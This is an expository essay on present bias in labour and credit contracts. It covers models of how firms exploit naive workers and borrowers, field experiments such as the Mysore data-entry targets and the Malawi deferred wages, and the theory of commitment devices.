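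The objection is that this standard overrules the person who has to do the work. On the day, the worker prefers track B, and it is not obvious why their earlier preference should count for more. An alternative is to treat the person at each date as a separate individual and call a change an improvement only if it makes none of them worse off. Gottlieb and Zhang consider this often too weak, because it leaves many outcomes unranked. The usual standard is also less clearly defined under hyperbolic discounting, where a person's trade-off between any two dates changes as those dates approach. For that case, Gottlieb and Zhang weight all periods equally, as the person would from far enough in the past.

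The firm's offer harms the worker in the job example by either standard. Whether the worker should have taken track A depends on the standard, but the other job takes the same effort as track B and pays 1 more, so it is better by the worker's preferences at any date. The case that the menu helps the doctoral student is weaker because it depends on the standard. The student gains 11 as judged in advance, but at the start the perceived gain from what they will actually do is slightly negative.

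### Gyms and credit cards

Economists worked out most of this theory for consumers before applying it to workers. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier showed in 2004 that firms selling goods with immediate costs and later benefits, such as gym visits, should charge little per use and make their money on a flat fee.

Suppose a gym member could go 20 days a month. Each visit brings 10 in later health benefits, and the effort it takes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A naive member with β = ½ expects to go every day if visits are free, for a gain of 20 × (10 − 5) = 100, and would pay a fee of up to 100. But they go only when the effort is below 5, which happens on half the days, and gain 10 × (10 − 2.5) = 75. A sophisticated member would pay at most 75. Free visits help both members exercise, and the naive one is harmed only if the fee is above 75.

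In 2006, DellaVigna and Malmendier reported that members of American health clubs who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Some members may have paid extra on purpose, to make it easier to go, so the figures alone do not prove that members were naive.

*Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2010) studies loans from competing lenders. A borrower takes out a loan to spend later and repays it in one or two installments. In a simple version of the model, repaying an installment of x gives the borrower a disutility of x²/200, and the lender charges interest only through the terms of the contract. A sophisticated borrower borrows 200, repays 100 twice, and gains 200 − 50 − 50 = 100.

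A naive borrower with β = ½ instead takes a loan of 300 that they can repay with 174 next month, or with 100 next month and 200 the month after. They expect to make the single payment, which has a disutility of 151, and so to gain 149. Next month, they compare that 151 with 50 + ½ × 200 = 150 for the two installments. They choose the installments and end up with a gain of only 300 − 50 − 200 = 50. In total, they repay 126 more in order to postpone 74 of the repayment by a month.

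The lender breaks even, so the borrower's loss comes from borrowing too much and repaying too late. The contract is the same for any β̂ above ½, so a borrower who only slightly underestimates their bias loses as much as a fully naive one. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that borrowers who overestimate their bias lose nothing.

### Long contracts and competition

A three-period example from Gottlieb and Zhang helps explain why the harm from such contracts vanishes as they get longer. A consumer with β = ½ has a total income of 90, gets √c of satisfaction from spending c in a period, and faces no interest. Spending 30 each period would be best. Competing firms offer the consumer 40 now, then a choice of either nothing next period and 250 in the last, or 40 next period and 10 in the last. The consumer plans to wait for the 250 but ends up choosing the 40 and 10.

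With more periods, firms repeat the offer, and each time the consumer puts off the lean period by one more period, so spending is low only in the last one. With ten periods and a total income of 300, the consumer spends about 32 in each of the first nine and 8 in the last. This gives the consumer almost 99 percent of the best possible satisfaction, compared with 96 percent over three periods.

In the three-period example, a sophisticated consumer would choose 60, 15 and 15, because they overvalue immediate spending when they sign. This is less satisfying than the naive consumer's 40, 40 and 10. Gottlieb and Zhang conclude that over long horizons, learning the truth about their bias can make people worse off. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's model, where people borrow for later use, sophisticated borrowers do best.

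Promising 250 to someone with an income of 90 also causes a technical problem. Citanna, Gottlieb and colleagues (2023), in *Corrigendum*, point out that if there is a limit to how much satisfaction money can bring, as the original theorem assumed, firms may be unable to promise a rich consumer enough. Every firm could then profit by changing its offer, so the market has no equilibrium. Citanna and colleagues prove that the result holds whenever an equilibrium exists, and that one always exists if satisfaction has no limit, as with √c.

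The harm does not vanish in every market:

- If firms cannot observe β, they have to distort the contracts, because a time-consistent consumer could sign the same one and actually wait for the 250, at a loss to the firm of 200.
- If consumers can deal with several firms at once, they can borrow elsewhere to get through the lean period and collect the 250. Firms then cannot offer the contract, and consumers are left with no protection against their bias.
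- If a monopolist sets the terms, the outcome is still efficient over a long horizon, but the consumer ends up worse off than without the contract and the firm earns more.

For work, long contracts make things worse for the worker. Suppose a worker has to write seven pages in three weeks, and writing e pages in a week takes e² units of effort. The contract requires one page in the first week. In the second week, the worker can either write 3½ pages, which the firm will accept as a finished report, or write two pages and leave four for the third week. The worker plans to finish in the second week. But when that week comes, the worker counts the third week's effort at only half, so the slower schedule seems to take 4 + ½ × 16 = 12 units, less than the 12.25 needed to finish. The worker therefore chooses the slower schedule and spends 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 units in total, compared with about 16 for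 an even schedule.

With β = ½, the worker doubles their output each week and does half the work in the last week, however long the project is. Over ten weeks, this takes more than three times the minimum effort. Firms can postpone a lean period to a single distant date, but a worker who postpones effort has to do more of it later. The favorable result for long savings contracts therefore does not apply to jobs in which the worker must complete a fixed amount of work.

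### Is it really present bias?

A contract that penalizes impatience does not prove that a firm is exploiting anyone. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) derives similar contracts for time-consistent borrowers. In its model, a borrower's patience varies at random from one period to the next. The borrower plans for each case and follows the plan, but may overestimate how often they will be patient.

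This changes the judgment about the consumer who spends 40, 40 and 10. If the person really values each period half as much as the one before and would still stand by that later, the best way to divide 90 is about 69, 17 and 4. By this standard, the contract makes them spend too late and is also inefficient over long horizons. Gottlieb and Zhang, in contrast, found that it left too little for the last period.

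If people have correct beliefs about their patience, firms still offer better terms to those who turn out to be patient. Competition then gives people the highest expected satisfaction possible when nobody else can observe their patience, so a regulator cannot improve on it. Heidhues and Kőszegi had argued that a model with rational, time-consistent borrowers would produce roughly the opposite kind of contract.

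Checking whether workers take the attractive option about as often as they predicted is therefore more informative about exploitation than the contract's shape, which does not settle the question. If nearly all of a firm's recruits expected to take track A and nearly all ended up on track B, the firm would have a hard time defending the offer with Chatterjee and Garrett's argument.

### Fee caps, exit rights and job protection

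Heidhues and Kőszegi's loan works only because a small delay triggers a large penalty. They consider a rule that limits each contract to a single interest rate on whatever the borrower postpones. In the example, lenders would then charge a naive borrower 80 percent interest, which offsets much of the bias without relying on a payment that the borrower will miss. The fully naive borrower would gain about 98 instead of 50, and one with β̂ = 0.55 would gain almost 100.

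Such a rule reliably helps only borrowers who are not too naive. If many are very naive, Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest adding a cap on interest rates. They compare their rule with the Federal Reserve's 2008 limits on mortgage prepayment penalties and with the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which restricted certain credit card fees and interest charges. Opponents argued that these measures would reduce lending. Lending also falls in the model, but there it is a benefit because naive borrowers had been borrowing too much.

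A right to leave the contract can also protect borrowers. If the consumer in the three-period example earns 30 in each period and can leave at any time, no firm will lend to them, because they would leave instead of repaying. The consumer therefore spends 30 each period, which is the best possible plan. But this right also prevents useful borrowing, for example by someone whose income will rise. Gottlieb and Zhang find that the right to leave can help strongly biased consumers over short horizons but never over long ones.

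The right to leave doesn't help the worker on the ordinary track, who can already leave. The worker stays to collect what the firm owes, whereas a borrower may leave with the lender's money.

Job protection can even make exploitation worse, because it lets the firm make larger promises credible. *When Protection Becomes Exploitation* (Englmaier, Fahn and colleagues, 2023) studies a three-period career in which the firm can dismiss the worker at a cost. The fast track promises high pay in the last period, but the worker believes this only if dismissing them would cost the firm at least as much as keeping them at that pay. If the worker produces 15 and dismissal is free, the firm can credibly promise at most 15. If dismissal costs 4, it can promise up to 19.

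With β = ½, no ordinary discounting and the same alternative job as before, the larger promise lets the firm cut the first period's wage from 10 to 9. Pay in the later periods stays at 11, so the worker never recovers the difference. A minimum wage does not help a naive worker either, because the firm responds by demanding more effort. Subsidies for career development also fail, because the firm can make the probation year harder.

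The paper cites evidence that fits the prediction about dismissal costs. When Italy raised these costs, wages fell slightly, mostly for young workers in new jobs. When Spain lowered them, the wages of the affected workers rose. This does not show that present bias was the cause, because new employees might also accept lower pay in return for a more secure job. Englmaier and colleagues reply that wages should then have risen for workers who already had a job, and that the Italian data do not show this.

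Teaching people about their bias can change what firms offer, so it may not be as safe a remedy as it seems. In *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (2026), Balzer and Young assume that people can, with effort, work out what they would really do, and that they make this effort when they would lose more from the contract than from the effort. Under these assumptions, a firm that exploits each person more can exploit fewer people.

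In the two-track example, suppose the effort of working this out varies evenly between 0 and 4 across workers, and those who do it insist on 11 for track B. If the firm pays naive workers 8, it saves 3 on each, but only the quarter of workers whose effort would exceed 3 remain naive, so it saves 0.75 per worker on average. If it pays them 9, it saves 2 on each, and the half whose effort would exceed 2 remain naive, so it saves 1 on average. The firm therefore pays 9, and naive workers are protected by the others' careful thinking.

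Now suppose a free course teaches this to the three quarters of workers who would find it easiest to learn. The rest would work it out only to avoid a loss of more than 3, so the firm can cut their pay to 8. Workers still gain on average in this example, but Balzer and Young show that such a course can leave people worse off overall. Competition can also backfire, because a firm that exploits naive people less than its rivals do makes an offer they find less attractive and loses them.

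Balzer and Young acknowledge a tension in assuming that people cannot predict their own behavior but know how much they will lose by mispredicting it. They suggest that people may know in general that they are prone to such mistakes, or may learn from experience. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a 2022 experiment that they cite, participants overestimated how much effort they would make later but became less naive after observing their own behavior. A 2022 study of payday loans found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated their future borrowing.

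## What happened when real workers were offered such contracts?

A firm exploits a naive worker by offering an attractive option that the worker will not take. An employer can also offer a worse contract that only workers who expect to slack off would want. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, offered such a contract to full-time data entry workers in India in a roughly year-long experiment.

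### Why anyone would choose a contract that never pays more

The ordinary contract paid a fixed rate for each field the worker typed correctly. The other contract paid the same rate if the worker reached a daily target, and half that rate if not. Economists call the second contract dominated, because it pays the same or less at every level of output.

Suppose a worker with β = ½ is paid 1 per unit at the end of the week, and producing e units in a day takes e²/20 units of effort. In advance, the worker wants to produce 10 units, but on the day, the worker gives the pay only half weight and stops at 5.

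Suppose the worker has chosen a target of 9 in advance. On the day, reaching it is worth ½ × 9 − 4.05 = 0.45. The best alternative, producing 2.5 units at half pay, is worth ¼ × 2.5 − 0.31 = 0.31. The worker therefore produces 9. Judged in advance, the worker's gain rises from 5 − 1.25 = 3.75 to 9 − 4.05 = 4.95.

A time-consistent worker produces 10 units with or without a target, so they gain nothing from setting one. If a network failure might make them miss it, they prefer the ordinary contract. A naive worker with β = ½ also turns the target down, because they expect to produce 10 units anyway. A worker who sets a target therefore probably has a self-control problem and knows it, but a worker who sets none may be time-consistent or naive.

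### A year in a data entry office

The researchers used a firm's office and software in Mysore for 13 months. The main results cover eight months, 102 workers and 8,423 worker-days. The workers were 24 years old on average and had 13 years of education. They earned 0.03 rupees for each correct field, plus 15 rupees for each day they came to work. Counting absences as zero, they typed about 5,300 fields a day and earned about 173 rupees.

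Each worker spent a quarter of their days, in random order, under each of four arrangements:

- the ordinary contract
- a target that the researchers imposed, at first 3,000, 4,000 or 5,000 fields
- a target that the worker chose that morning
- a target that the worker chose the evening before

Workers could always choose a target of zero, which amounted to the ordinary contract. When present and given the choice, they set a positive target 36 percent of the time, or 28 percent if absences count as zero targets. One worker in six never set a positive target, and the quarter who set them most often did so at least 60 percent of the time.

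The table gives the average change in daily output and earnings compared with the ordinary contract.

| Arrangement | Fields typed | Earnings in rupees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choice the evening before | +150 | +4.60 |
| Choice that morning | +73 | +2.32 |
| Imposed target, lowest level | +3 | −1.55 |
| Imposed target, middle level | +213 | +3.13 |
| Imposed target, highest level | +334 | +5.01 |

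The output gains from evening choice and from the two higher imposed targets are statistically significant, but only evening choice produced a statistically significant gain in earnings. Workers missed the imposed targets between 8.6 and 14.1 percent of the time, and each miss cost them half their piece-rate pay for the day. They missed only 2.6 percent of the targets they had chosen themselves.

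Taken together, the two kinds of choice raised output by 2 percent. Workers often chose no target, so the effect on days when they did choose one was about 6 percent. The researchers later raised the piece rate by a third on randomly chosen days, and output rose by 11 percent. By that measure, choosing a target increased output as much as an 18 percent higher piece rate would have, without the employer paying more per field.

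Workers chose low targets, averaging about 2,700 fields, or roughly half a normal day's output. In the simple model, a target below what the worker would produce anyway has no effect, and the lowest imposed target had none on average. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers hurried to reach their target before a network slowdown could stop them, then continued because further fields still earned the full rate. This explanation is plausible, but it means the effect depends on risk as well as present bias.

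The model also predicts that workers will set targets more readily the evening before, when the effort is further away, but on average they did not. Kaur and colleagues found that workers at reliable computers did set targets more often in the evening, by 6.6 percentage points, while those at computers sensitive to network problems did so slightly less often. The second group may have wanted to see how the network was running first. Because the researchers looked for this explanation only after the prediction had failed, the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the main results.

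### Harder work before payday

The researchers also assigned each worker at random to a weekly payday on Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday. Output rose by about 8 percent from the beginning of the pay week to the end, and attendance was 7.7 percentage points higher on payday than at the start. Because paydays fell on different days of the week, a habit of working harder before the weekend cannot explain these increases.

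Judging by how workers responded to the higher piece rate, it would take a 24 percent rise in pay to raise output by 8 percent. The workers therefore acted as if a wage due in six days were worth about a fifth less than one due that evening. At a constant rate, this means discounting by about 4 percent a day, which would make a payment due in a year worth less than a millionth of its face value, and nobody saves or borrows as if they discounted the future that heavily.

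Hyperbolic discounting fits the pattern of output better. If a payment due in s days counts as 1/(1 + 0.04s) of its value, a wage six days away counts as 81 percent and one a year away as about 6 percent. The β-δ formula does not fit well because it predicts that output jumps on payday, when the pay is no longer in the future. Output rose through most of the week but dipped slightly on payday, when workers had to stop 20 minutes early to collect their money.

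Workers whose payday effect was larger than average set targets more often than the others did, by 13.8 percentage points overall and by 20.6 points after two months on the job. The option to choose a target raised their output by 482 fields, or 9 percent, relative to other workers, for whom it had no detectable effect. Overweighting the present would explain both their response to paydays and their choice of targets.

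Part of this evidence is less convincing. On days when payday-sensitive workers could choose a target, their earnings no longer rose on payday. Kaur and colleagues expected this, since a target matters less when the pay is close. But they had classed workers as payday-sensitive by their output on days with the ordinary contract, and used those same days as the comparison. A worker who happened to do well on a few ordinary paydays would have been classed as payday-sensitive, and their payday effect would have seemed to disappear on other days even if the targets did nothing. The link between paydays and the choice of targets does not have this problem, because workers made those choices on days not used to class them.

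### Confusion, signalling and experience

The results are useful evidence about self-control only if workers understood the targets they set, and they seem to have. During training, workers tried both contracts and then scored 93 percent on average in a quiz about them. More educated workers set targets more often, and demand for targets did not fall over the months.

Workers probably didn't set targets to impress the employer. The employer could see everyone's output, and a worker who types 6,000 fields without a target should be more impressive than one who needs a target to do it. The firm had also told workers that the job was a one-time contract and that it would not give them reference letters. A wish to impress also wouldn't explain why payday-sensitive workers set more targets.

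A third possibility is that workers aimed for a certain weekly income. If so, a productive day should have led to less work on the following days, especially near payday, but it did not.

The researchers could not rule out that people like having a goal to reach. This might explain some of the rise in output, but not the payday effect or its link with the choice of targets.

In the early weeks, payday-sensitive workers and the others set targets about equally often, probably because many were trying them out. Later the others largely lost interest, while demand among the payday-sensitive workers held steady or rose slightly. A quarter of the payday-sensitive workers had set no targets in their first ten days, and after two months this group set them 15 percentage points more often. They may have started out naive and learned about their bias. The payday effect did not change with experience,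 so workers seem to have learned to manage their bias without getting rid of it.

*Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements* (2010), an earlier paper on the experiment by the same researchers, gives slightly different numbers. In its pilot data, workers set targets 35 percent of the time, and the option raised output by 2.3 percent. The 2013 working paper already has the published figures of 36 percent for take-up and 18 percent for the equivalent raise.

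The 2010 paper also found that sitting near an above-average colleague raised a worker's output by 5 percent and made them 5 percentage points less likely to set a target, as if the colleague served the same purpose as a target. The research center J-PAL's summary, *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, reports that workers became more likely to set a target. The summary is probably wrong, because the 2010 paper is the researchers' own account and bases an argument on the decrease.

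### Wages paid three months late

The payday effect is a reason for employers to pay often. Frequent pay helps people who put off work, but it can hurt those who find it hard to save. Some of the data entry workers asked management to hold back their wages for weeks so that they could save for large purchases.

Brune, Chyn and Kerwin (2021), in *Pay Me Later*, studied workers on a tea estate in Malawi who could have part of their wages held back for three months without interest. Prices were rising by about 15 percent a year, so the money lost almost 4 percent of its value while they waited. Of the 1,897 workers told about the scheme, 46 percent agreed to join, and the researchers enrolled a randomly chosen half of them. The enrolled workers put aside 14 percent of their wages on average, and fewer than 3 percent left early. When the researchers offered the scheme again, about 80 percent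 signed up, so most had probably not joined by mistake.

Enrolled workers harvested 4.9 percent more tea than those who had wanted to join but were not selected. Later pay should make present-biased workers work less, but the pay for extra tea usually still came on the next ordinary payday. Each worker set a minimum amount to take home and a maximum to defer, and on average the deferral reached its maximum at a fortnightly wage of about 11,000 kwacha, below the average wage of about 14,600. The scheme therefore delayed wages that workers would have earned anyway, and having less cash in the meantime may have given them a reason to pick more.

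Brune and colleagues also looked for a payday effect and found none. Their workers were paid a week after the end of each two-week period, whereas the data entry workers were paid on the evening of the last day. Present bias could explain the different results, because on the tea estate pay was still at least a week away on the last day of the period.

Self-control problems explain part of the demand for the scheme. Workers who called spending on temptations their biggest obstacle to saving were 12 percentage points more likely to be interested. In a follow-up experiment, some workers had to hand over cash themselves instead of having the firm deduct it. They signed up about as often as workers with automatic deductions but saved half as much. But people who reported no self-control problems also joined in large numbers, and Brune and colleagues conclude that many workers lacked a safe and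 convenient place to keep money.

Delaying pay can also reduce productivity. Brune and colleagues discuss a 2020 study in which workers became more productive when they received some of their pay early, apparently because they worried less about money and were more attentive. Those workers did tasks that required concentration during the lean season, whereas the tea workers did physical work during their highest-earning months.

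### How strong the bias is

Experiments that ask people to choose between amounts of money often find little present bias. This may be because people don't spend money the moment they receive it, so being paid today doesn't necessarily mean enjoying the money today. Effort is different, because people bear it when they do the work.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, compared present bias in choices about work and about money. Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. The estimated β was about 0.89 for work and 0.97 for money. Those who were more present-biased about work were also more likely to want a binding commitment to their earlier plan. The data entry workers also behaved differently with money than with work. Their choices between, for example, 20 rupees now and 24 in three days did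 not predict how strongly they responded to paydays.

In 2021, Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer combined 220 estimates of β from experiments of this type. The average was close to 0.9 for work and above 0.95 for money. Stephen Cheung, Agnieszka Tymula and Xueting Wang included more kinds of studies in another 2021 meta-analysis and found a stronger present bias. Their average β was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. After correcting for the tendency to publish striking results, they estimated an overall β of 0.87. In both meta-analyses, the estimates differed widely between studies.

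The target experiment gives an upper limit on β. In the β-δ model, 1/β is at least 1 plus the percentage rise in output from a target, divided by the responsiveness of output to pay. For the average worker who set a target, output rose 6 percent and the responsiveness was 0.33, so 1/β is at least 1 + 0.06/0.33 = 1.18 and β is at most 0.85. For the payday-sensitive workers, about two in five, output rose 28 percent, so β is at most 0.54. These figures assume that targets work only by counteracting present bias. If workers also enjoyed reaching a goal, the true β could be higher.

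Many of the theoretical examples use β = ½ or ⅓, which makes the arithmetic easy but describes only strongly present-biased workers. With β = 0.9, the worker with the four-week report would write it on the first Saturday, because 3 is less than 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The unused options that steered the doctoral student and Alice would no longer work, because both would carry out their original plans.

When β = 0.9, a principal who only wants a project finished has little to gain from designing the best menu. Offering only the least-effort route requires a reward at most 11 percent larger, so it matters much less that the best menu is hard to compute.

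A mild bias can still do significant harm if the worker faces the same decision again and again, as with Akerlof's box and the promotion that is always a year away. Some workers may also have a β near ½ even if the average β is 0.9, and a principal can design a menu for them.

The laboratory figures may understate the bias. In many experiments, chance decides which of a participant's choices will count, so participants can't be certain that any one choice will take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was about to start. Present bias was far greater when the result of the choice was certain as well as immediate, as it is for an employee who can stop working at any time.

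Not all postponed work comes from present bias, however. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Matthew Gibson and two co-authors told participants about their own past choices. Participants' responses fit optimism about the future, but not present bias alone. Someone who always expects next week to be easier will see little need for a target, which may be one reason few people ask for commitments. Such a worker may benefit more from a record of their past delays than from a change in the menu.

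### Did factory discipline serve the workers?

Before factories imposed discipline, many English textile workers rented space or machines, were paid by the piece and chose their own hours. They often took Monday off, and sometimes Tuesday, then worked long hours toward the end of the week. Factories later introduced fixed hours and fines for lateness, talking or looking out of the window, even for workers on piece rates. Of 32 linen mills in Belfast in the 1890s, 29 fined people for being slightly late, and 21 locked out pieceworkers who came a few minutes late, so the mills also lost a day of their output.

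The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 1994 that workers valued this discipline because it made them work as hard as they had earlier wanted to. A piece rate already rewards effort, so an employer who only needed workers to care about output would have had no reason for such rules. In their 2010 paper, Kaur and colleagues support Clark and consider two other explanations. One is that factories introduced rules because they paid fixed wages, which protected workers from risk, but in that case effort should not have risen, and it did. The other is that factories needed rules because one worker's absence held up others, but Clark found that this did not fit the historical evidence.

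Many historians, and economists such as Stephen Marglin, argue instead that factory owners forced discipline on workers, perhaps because farmers who had lost access to land had few alternatives. An owner also loses money when machines stand idle on Monday, whatever the workers would have preferred in advance.

The Mysore experiment partly supports each view. Some workers chose penalties for themselves, and in the final survey about 70 percent agreed that rules against absence would help them come to work more often. But they chose low targets, rarely missed them and could return to the ordinary contract the next day. The two higher targets that the researchers imposed raised output by 4 and 6 percent without a significant rise in earnings. A mill's rules were more like these imposed targets than the ones workers chose, since nobody could opt out for a day.

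The 2015 paper also used a story about a boat trip on the Yangtze to illustrate why workers might want discipline. An Englishwoman objects to a man whipping the oarsmen, and her host explains that the oarsmen own the boat and hired him. The researchers attributed the story to the economist Steven Cheung, but acknowledged in a 2022 erratum that it does not appear in his article. Cheung had written about men who towed boats from the shore and agreed to have someone whip them because nobody could measure how hard each man pulled. His example is about the difficulty of measuring individual effort in a team, so it is not evidence that workers want help with self-control.

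In a companion paper from 2014, Kaur and colleagues showed that if firms cannot tell biased workers from unbiased ones, the unbiased may have to accept riskier pay, costly monitoring or lower wages because of the biased workers. Strict factory rules can then spread even where many workers do not need them, and the researchers suggest that legal limits on working hours or monitoring could make workers better off.

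## How do these interventions relate to commitment devices?

A daily target was a commitment device when the data entry worker chose it and a restriction when the researchers imposed it, although the pay rule was the same.

### What counts as a commitment device

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2010), in *Commitment Devices*, review the research on such arrangements. Their 2009 working paper defines a commitment device as an arrangement that a person enters into and that makes some of their own future choices more expensive or impossible. It must also meet two conditions:

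- Its main purpose is to help the person carry out their own plan, and what threatens the plan is the person, not a change in prices or somebody else's behavior.
- The person does not use it to influence others.

A season ticket to the opera is a commitment device if the buyer wants to make sure they go, but not if they want to keep their husband from a football game or just expect the tickets to sell out. An observer therefore cannot tell from the terms alone whether a contract is a commitment device. Bryan and colleagues also exclude contracts that pay people to give up their freedom, such as a job with fixed hours that someone takes for the wage, though they admit that the line is blurry.

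In the three-week course, an intermediate deadline is a restriction if the instructor imposes it and a commitment device if the student asks for it in order to get started. If the student asks for it so that a project partner will start on time, it is not a commitment device because it fails the second condition.

The route through b and c that got the doctoral student to start is not a commitment device. It doesn't penalize any choice, and it works because the student wrongly expects to take it. The unused loan in Bond and Sigurdsson's savings contract is different, because the saver signs up knowing how it would tempt them. An unused option can therefore be a commitment device if it works because people correctly predict their own behavior.

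### Why naive workers do not ask for one

Suppose the reward for the course is 20. A student with β = ½ then finishes with or without the intermediate deadline, but the deadline saves them 2 units of effort. A sophisticated student foresees this before the course starts and would give up as much as 2 units of later reward to have the deadline. A naive student expects to do one project in each of the last two weeks anyway, so the deadline seems only to add the risk of missing it through illness.

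A partially naive student asks for the deadline only if they expect to put off the first project in the second week. They expect this if 1 + 9β̂ < 4 + 4β̂, or β̂ < 0.6. A student who knows they are present-biased but believes their β is 0.7 therefore doesn't ask for the deadline.

The instructor can impose the deadline on all the students, and it saves the naive student the same 2 units. Others may also see a person's bias more clearly than the person does. Laibson's *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* describes an online experiment by Anastassia Fedyk in which participants had an average β of 0.82. They estimated other participants' β at 0.87 and their own at 1.03, which amounts to no bias.

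### Temptation without a change of mind

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the wish for a smaller menu without assuming that preferences change over time. In their account, each option has a value u, which measures how good it is when nothing else is available, and a temptation value v. The person picks the option with the highest u + v. The value of the whole menu is

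(highest u + v on the menu) − (highest v on the menu).

If the person picks something other than the most tempting option, the utility lost by resisting is the gap in v between the two options. Suppose writing a report has u = 10 and v = 0, and watching a film has u = 4. The film's v is 4 if it is mildly tempting and 8 if it is very tempting.

| Menu | Mildly tempting film | Very tempting film |
| --- | --- | --- |
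| Report only | 10 | 10 |
| Report or film | 10 − 4 = 6, writes the report | 12 − 8 = 4, watches the film |
| Film only | 4 | 4 |

In both cases the worker would rather have no film available. When the film is only mildly tempting, they would write the report anyway, so removing the film only spares them the strain of resisting it.

This suggests a way to tell the two accounts apart. A sophisticated present-biased worker who expects to write the report gains nothing from removing the film, while a tempted worker would pay to remove it. The accounts also differ on the effect of adding an option that the worker does not take. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, such an option can never make a menu more attractive, because it leaves the first term unchanged and may raise the second. But a naive present-biased worker may sign up because of it, as the doctoral student did.

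Séverine Toussaert's *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control through Menu Choices* (2018) reports the first of these tests, a laboratory experiment in which participants worked on a tedious task and could have a tempting story made unavailable. About 38 percent wanted this when it was free and 26 percent when it cost them something. Between a quarter and a third of participants wanted the story removed even though they expected not to read it, which present bias alone does not explain. Nearly all of those in this group who still had access to the story resisted reading it.

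Neither account fits everyone. In a later experiment by Toussaert, cited in an earlier draft of *Who Chooses Commitment?*, only a third of participants made choices fully consistent with any model of time inconsistency or costly self-control.

*Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that Gul and Pesendorfer are too strict in assuming that combining two menus never produces one worse than both. Suppose a film tempts the worker on half of all evenings and a computer game on the other half, and resisting either lowers the worker's utility by 4. With only the film or only the game in the house, the expected loss from resisting is 2. With both, it is 4, so the combined menu is worse than either.

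### Why few people pay to commit

If people foresee their self-control problems, firms should be able to sell them restrictions on their own future choices, but few do. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) notes that experimenters usually persuade only a minority of participants to commit and that participants rarely pay much to do so. Almost no such products exist that behavioral economists did not help create, though his 2018 lecture lists a few, such as software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand.

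His explanation starts with a chore that takes about an hour, such as signing up for a retirement plan. The cost of doing it varies from day to day, with an average of $20, and each day of delay costs $5. Suppose the daily cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and a sophisticated person has β = 0.7. Without a deadline, this person does the chore on the first day when it costs less than about $14.70, and the total cost, including delay, averages about $16. A person without present bias would wait for a day when the chore costs less than $20, and the total would average $15. A deadline that forces the chore on the first day costs $20 on average.

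Procrastination therefore wastes only about $1, while the deadline would add $4 in costs because the person could no longer choose a convenient day. If each day of delay costs $15 instead of $5, the deadline becomes worthwhile, but it saves the sophisticated person only about $1.30. Someone with β̂ = 0.85 would expect to save about 4 cents. Laibson finds that demand for a commitment almost disappears if setting it up costs $5, including the hassle. If delay is very costly, the person does the chore at once and needs no deadline.

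This explains why people rarely commit to a single chore whose cost varies a lot. Laibson leaves open how many real chores vary this much in cost. If the cost hardly varies, as with Akerlof's box, being free to choose the day has little value and a deadline is worth much more.

### Employers and governments that supply the restriction

Workplaces are full of deadlines, progress reports and attendance rules. Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle in his 2018 lecture, because firms should be eager to advertise such rules if workers are sophisticated and should drop them if workers are naive.

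He proposes that people choose employers by reputation, without trying to predict their own behavior. Suppose an effort of e costs the worker e²/2 and produces e, and competing firms pay workers everything they produce. Judged in advance, the best effort is 1, which gives the worker a gain of ½. A present-biased worker with β = ½ who chooses freely on the day exerts an effort of only ½ and gains 0.375. A firm that punishes low effort severely enough gets everyone to choose 1, so its workers report a gain of ½, which attracts more recruits. The recruits see that people do well there but do not know the strict rules are the reason, so the firm has no reason to advertise them.

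On the workday, the strict firm's workers would like to leave for an easier firm. At that moment, working at the strict firm is worth −½ + ½ × 1 = 0 to them, while working at an easier firm would be worth −0.125 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.125. They stay because changing jobs takes time. By Bryan and colleagues' definition, the strict firm's rules are restrictions rather than commitment devices, because the workers did not join in order to control themselves.

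Laibson doubts that employers commonly exploit workers through an attractive but unused contract, because workers complain about being overworked and seldom about being lured into doing too little. This argument fits offers that let the worker slack off for less pay, but it fits less well when a promotion is always a year away, because that worker might complain about being stuck.

Reputation also gives an incomplete picture. Former workers may not yet know about damage to their health, or whether they saved enough for retirement. Employers can press staff for good reviews, and gyms do not publish how often their members come. At home there is usually nobody to enforce a rule. Laibson sees a stronger case in these areas for government restrictions such as compulsory retirement saving, seat belt laws and cigarette taxes.

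### Gym members who also committed to exercising less

Economists have often assumed that people who accept a penalty on themselves know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they came at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. A time-consistent person has no reason to choose the conditional payment, but 64 percent of members chose it when the threshold was 8 visits, 49 percent when it was 12, and 32 percent when it was 16.

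The researchers then offered the reverse, a contract that paid $80 only if the member came fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 percent accepted. About half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less, which makes no sense as a means of self-control.

Carrera and colleagues attribute much of the demand for commitment contracts to errors and to a tendency to say yes to offers. Even random errors can inflate demand. If 5 percent of people want a contract and 10 percent of all choices are mistakes, 4.5 percent choose it because they want it and 9.5 percent choose it by mistake, so measured demand is 14 percent. Inattention does not seem to explain the demand, because only 3.5 percent of participants failed an attention check.

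Real demand for commitment should also be low when effort is uncertain. Suppose a visit is worth 8, its effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and a member expects a present bias of β̂ = 0.8. Without a commitment, the member expects to go when the effort is below 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, for an average gain of 0.64 × (8 − 3.2) = 3.07 a day. A binding promise to go every day would bring an average of only 8 − 5 = 3, so the member declines it.

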